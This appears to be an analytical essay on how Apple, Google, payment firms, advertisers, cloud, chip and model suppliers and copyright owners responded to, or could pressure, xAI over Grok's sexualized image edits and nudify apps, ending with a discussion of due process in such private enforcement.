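On 9 January 2026, the day X limited @Grok's pictures to subscribers, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the sexual images. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* sets out their argument that both companies' rules already prohibited such content, and that ignoring Grok would undermine the companies' claims in court that their app stores were safer than direct downloads.

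Satter, reporting for Reuters, got no immediate reply from either company. Women's groups made the same demand, but the Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* found both apps still in both stores later that month.

Apple was doing more in private. NBC News later obtained a letter that Apple had sent the senators on 30 January, and The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* describes what happened:

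1. Apple found that both apps broke its guidelines and asked their developers for a plan to improve content moderation.
2. It rejected a first update because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. It reviewed new versions of both apps. X had mostly fixed its violations, but Grok had not, so Apple rejected Grok's update and warned that it might remove the app.
4. After further changes, it approved Grok.

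This is the clearest known case in which an outside company made a specific demand about Grok and got a changed product. The Next Web also attributes the restrictions X and xAI announced that month to the threat. That is harder to establish, because the published accounts of the letter don't date the individual steps, and several governments were making threats at the same time.

Apple's guidelines prohibit "offensive, insensitive, upsetting" content whether or not it is illegal. Pressure from Apple could therefore explain why X's rule on altered photographs applies worldwide, but not why X blocks newly generated images country by country. Apple was probably one cause among several.

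Apple also accepted an incomplete fix. In April, NBC News documented dozens of cases from the previous month in which people had used Grok to put women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes, although the volume was far lower than in January, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

Whether Google pressed xAI as hard as Apple did, or at all, is unknown. According to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, neither Apple nor Google published a reply to the senators, and only Apple's has surfaced.

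Researchers could measure Apple's influence by sending the same requests to Grok's iPhone app, its Android app and its website. If the iPhone app refused more often, Apple's review would be the most likely reason. If all three behaved alike, Apple's review might have changed all of them, or it might have had no effect.

### San Francisco's letters about 13 apps

In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to Apple about eight apps and to Google about five. The developers advertised the apps mainly as face-swapping tools, but investigators found that they could also make fake nude images of real people. According to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026), Chiu wanted the companies to stop processing payments for the developers and to check regularly for replacement apps, and he gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply.

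Courts have often treated app stores as distributors of other companies' products, a role that Section 230 protects. According to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026), Chiu tried to get around this by focusing on in-app payments, which the stores process and take a share of. He accused Apple and Google of helping to sell illegal images. A 2025 California law had widened liability for businesses that help people create or distribute sexual deepfakes.

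Google said it had removed all five of its apps. Of the eight apps in Apple's store, Apple had removed three and told the developers of four others to fix violations or face removal, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*. Apple's statement didn't account for the eighth. Between them, the companies removed eight apps within days, which was fast compared with San Francisco's pursuit of 16 nudify websites one by one over much of 2024 and 2025.

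Chiu's legal theory might also apply to Grok, whose image tools now require a subscription. Apple normally takes a share of subscriptions bought in iPhone apps, so the paywall may have given Apple income from the pictures that remained.

### The $3.9 billion estimate

The most quoted figure about this trade comes from Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (19 October 2026). The watchdog group set up four test accounts for a 13-year-old boy and found 135 nudify apps that the accounts could download. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that these apps had been downloaded 5.5 billion times and had brought in $3.9 billion in revenue worldwide.

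Earlier in 2026 the project had reported $122 million in lifetime revenue and 483 million downloads. Its revenue estimate rose 32-fold within months, and its download estimate rose 11-fold. Nudification can't have grown that fast, so the earlier and later estimates must cover different kinds of app.

The project's search terms probably explain most of the difference. For the October report, it searched for phrases such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator" as well as "nudify", and tested the first 15 results for each. Searches like these return some of the store's most popular apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that the project counted tools that could put someone in a bikini or lingerie, that it did not say how many of the 135 could produce full nudity, and that Apple disputed the label for some editing apps.

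AppMagic's figure of $3.9 billion covers everything customers spent in these 135 apps, including on ordinary edits such as brightening photographs. It is therefore an upper limit on what the apps earned from nudification, and the true amount may be a small fraction of it.

It is unclear whether the total includes Grok. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives Grok as an example of the apps behind the figure, but the project's headline findings don't break the revenue down by app. Grok could have met the test, since it has edited images of many people to show them in bikinis. If Grok is included, the total also counts revenue from subscribers who only wanted a chatbot.

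The $3.9 billion is the apps' revenue, but Sherman, who campaigns for action against the stores, also describes it as revenue that Apple and Google made. If customers paid that amount and the stores took a 30% commission on all of it, the stores' share would be about $1.2 billion. The same commission on the earlier $122 million would be about $37 million. When the three senators wrote to the companies again in November, they put the apps' revenue at "over $100 million", which is much easier to defend.

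### The stores' conflict of interest

Even $37 million is trivial to Apple, so the commission on nudify apps can hardly explain why it missed them. But the commission is still awkward for Apple because, as 9to5Mac points out, the company has defended charging developers up to 30% partly by saying that the money pays for reviews that keep the store safe. The Tech Transparency Project found that both stores showed ads for nudify apps to its teenage test accounts, so the stores were also earning money by promoting the apps.

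With Grok, the conflict was different. xAI and X had sued Apple in August 2025, alleging that it favored ChatGPT in the App Store, and removing Grok would have given them more material for the lawsuit. Google sells a rival chatbot, Gemini, and would also have been suspected of favoritism. A store that competes with an app, or promotes the app's competitor, has trouble penalizing that app credibly, even when the penalty is deserved.

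Public exposure seems to have affected the stores much as it did Meta's Instagram tool. Three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked Apple for comment on the October report, Apple announced that apps must prevent and remove non-consensual intimate imagery, and tightened its ban on hidden features. Apple had already removed 25 of the apps the project identified, and Google had removed six.

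### What app stores can't reach

Apple and Google review an app before it goes on sale, but a developer can add a nudify tool later or hide one behind a payment screen. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that used these methods while posing as harmless tools. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

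The senators' letters of 18 November deal mainly with this problem. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026) reports that the senators asked whether Apple and Google can identify repeat offenders and monitor apps after approval. They also asked Meta why advertisements for nudify apps kept appearing on Facebook and Instagram despite its ban. The letters carry no penalty for a poor answer, though Sherman notes that Democrats will soon control the Senate. Five days later, Virginia and Oregon sued the maker instead, according to Rankin's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (2026).

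Removal also does little about apps that people already have. The nudify apps that Apple and Google took down kept working on the Tech Transparency Project's test phones. If Apple had removed Grok in January, iPhone users could no longer have downloaded or updated the app, but those who already had it could have kept using it until xAI changed something on its own servers.

Websites also don't need an app store. The 16 deepfake nude sites that San Francisco sued had more than 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). X and Grok both have websites, and Wired found its examples on Grok's website months after Apple had approved the app.

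Competition policy may widen this gap. Since 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has made Apple allow other app stores on iPhones. One of them began offering a pornography app in 2025, over Apple's objections. The change gives developers a way around Apple's decisions, whether fair or unfair.

### Payment firms

Card networks have one of the strongest records of any supplier in pressuring platforms to change. In December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, a pornography site that relied on uploads. Mastercard and Visa soon blocked payments on the site with their cards, and within days Pornhub took down every video from an unverified uploader, which was most of its collection. Pornhub had begun restricting new uploads before the card networks left, so the column was responsible for some of the change.

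Payment firms have also put pressure on Civitai, a small merged product where people make pictures with AI models and post them. The site banned models and pictures of real people in May 2025, when payment processors were objecting to its sexual content and the Take It Down Act was becoming law.

Sherman recalls that 47 attorneys general wrote to technology and financial companies in August 2025, asking them to act against non-consensual images. Card networks apparently made no public threat against X when the surge came four months later. They had less leverage over X than over Pornhub, because most of @Grok's pictures before the paywall were requested by people who paid nothing. After February 2026, dropping the whole company would also have cut off Starlink's customers, who had no part in the matter.

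### Advertisers

In November 2023 Musk endorsed an antisemitic post, and a watchdog group showed big companies' advertisements appearing next to pro-Nazi content on X. Apple, Disney, IBM and others stopped advertising there. Musk publicly told them, in obscene terms, that he didn't want them back. X sued the watchdog, and in 2024 it sued a trade association of advertisers. Within days, the association shut down its small program on harmful content.

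The boycott cost X a lot of money and changed little about how it ran the site. It might have changed more at a company that depends on advertising, as YouTube's owner does. YouTube tightened its rules in 2017 after large advertisers found their brands next to extremist videos. X's owner was willing to lose the income, and since the merger X also has a parent company that sells rocket launches and satellite internet. Advertisers have less influence over a feed when other businesses can pay for it.

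### Cloud, chip and model suppliers

After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network on which some users had encouraged violence, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. To get back into Apple's store that spring, it agreed that its iPhone app would hide posts that its software labeled as hate, though they stayed visible on its website.

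Parler was small and rented its servers. Google, Meta and SpaceX own most of theirs, so no cloud company could take them offline the way one did Parler. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of Grok's competitors. Of the four companies in the table, only OpenAI could lose most of its servers if another company decided to cut it off.

Chip makers are worse placed to intervene. A chip that Nvidia has sold keeps working even if Nvidia disapproves of the buyer, and the same chip can generate an abusive picture or help design a drug. Nvidia also wants its customers to grow. On 6 January 2026, during the worst of the surge, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia.

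Governments have tried to use chip makers for other purposes, with mixed results. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed a slower version that met the rules and sold it there until Washington tightened the rules a year later. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of these slower chips. The restriction changed what Nvidia sold, but a supplier that loses money by complying will look for ways to sell as much as the law allows.

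Suppliers of AI models can withdraw more easily because they provide a continuing service. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX was buying, and accused Musk's companies of breaking contracts. It lifted the restriction on 2 December. The dispute shows that a supplier will cut off part of a very large company when its own interests are at stake, although in this case those interests were commercial and Cursor had other models to offer, including SpaceX's.

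### Copyright owners

Copyright owners supply characters, music and text, and they can sue when an AI company uses these without a license. In December 2025 Disney sent Google a letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights with its AI tools, and within days YouTube took down dozens of AI-made videos of Disney characters. Google could act quickly because it ran YouTube. As with Sora's copyright rules, a merged company yielded to a rich copyright owner whose work it wanted to use.

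The woman in the altered photograph may also own a copyright. If she took the picture herself, she normally does, and she can send X a takedown notice. Section 230 doesn't protect X against copyright claims. But copyright protects the picture, and only incidentally her body or reputation. If a friend took the picture, the friend owns the rights. And when she posted it, she gave X a broad license to use and modify it, which would help X defend Grok's use of it.

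### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Pressing suppliers is less necessary under Kraakman's conditions when the wrongdoer is as rich and easy to find as SpaceX. But the European case over Grok was still open after ten months, while Apple got changes within weeks. Whether the other conditions are met depends on the supplier.

| Supplier | Its own reasons to act | Power over a merged company | How easily it can detect misconduct |
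|---|---|---|---|
| App stores | Reputation, set against commissions and fear of lawsuits | Strong over apps, none over websites | Can test an app, but developers hide features |
| Card networks | Reputation and legal risk | Strong over paid tools, weak over free ones | See payments but not pictures, so they rely on complaints |
| Advertisers | Reputation | Weak if the owner has other income | Can see public posts but not private use |
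| Cloud companies | Few, as long as the customer pays | Strong over companies that rent, none over those that own | Mostly don't look at what customers store |
| Chip makers | Almost none | Weak once they have sold the chip | Can't see what a chip is making |
| Copyright owners | Strong, but only for their own works | Strong if they can afford to sue | Already search for copies of their works |

App stores fit the conditions best for Grok. They can inspect the product without seeing anyone's private pictures, and xAI can't replace the iPhone. The law would have to give them an incentive to act, as San Francisco is trying to do. Card networks are the next best fit, and the paywall has probably strengthened their position. Copyright owners already have an incentive, but legal pressure wouldn't make Disney responsible for protecting a stranger's photograph.

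### Due process and lawful speech

A court that orders a company to remove something has to hear both sides, give reasons and allow an appeal. Apple privately threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, under a rule broad enough to cover much satire, and the public found out months later from a leaked letter. Apple's demand was reasonable in this case, but it could use the same procedure against a political app, and the public would have no way of knowing.

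Apple has already used its power in ways that worry the senators who wanted Grok removed. Their January letter contrasted the stores' inaction over Grok with their "speedy decisions" to drop apps that people use to report the presence of immigration officers, which the senators consider lawful. Apple removed the best known of these, ICEBlock, in October 2025 after the US attorney general demanded it. The senators' complaints are consistent, since they want illegal content removed and lawful apps left alone. The problem is that Apple decides what counts as illegal, often while an official is pressing it.

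Payment firms have a similar history. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, although no court had convicted it of anything. A small site that can't risk losing its card payments will remove far more than anyone asked for. In July 2025, after payment companies objected to some games about sexual violence on the site itch.io, it hid all its adult games from search, though most had nothing to do with the complaint.

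American courts offer some protection when the pressure comes from an official. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had persuaded Visa and Mastercard to drop Backpage, a classified ads site, by hinting at legal consequences. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *NRA v. Vullo*. But nobody can challenge pressure they don't know about, and neither ruling helps when a supplier acts on its own.

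A law made through public procedure can still restrict more than a company's private demand. In January 2025 Apple, Google, Amazon and Microsoft removed TikTok from their stores because an act of Congress required it (Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Ricketts Statement on TikTok Being Removed From App Stores*, 2025). Congress had debated the law openly and the Supreme Court had upheld it, but it covered an entire app full of lawful videos. Apple's private demand left people free to use Grok for everything the demand didn't cover.

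The Santa Clara Principles, which civil society groups and academics first issued in 2018, ask companies that remove content to explain the decision, offer an appeal and publish figures on removals. The EU's Digital Services Act makes much of this compulsory for app stores, which have to give developers reasons and a way to complain. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital rights groups argue that payment and cloud companies should generally stay out of decisions about content, because they can only cut off a whole site.

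For a product like Grok, officials could publish any demand they make to an app store, cite the law they rely on and identify the feature they object to. San Francisco's letters came close to this. Apple could also publish its reasons when it rejects an update from an app with millions of users. Advance notice would be a mistake for disguised nudify apps, because their developers would use the time to upload replacements. Apple could remove those apps first and hear appeals afterwards. SpaceX is too large and visible to disappear before a hearing, so Apple could hear its case before removing Grok.
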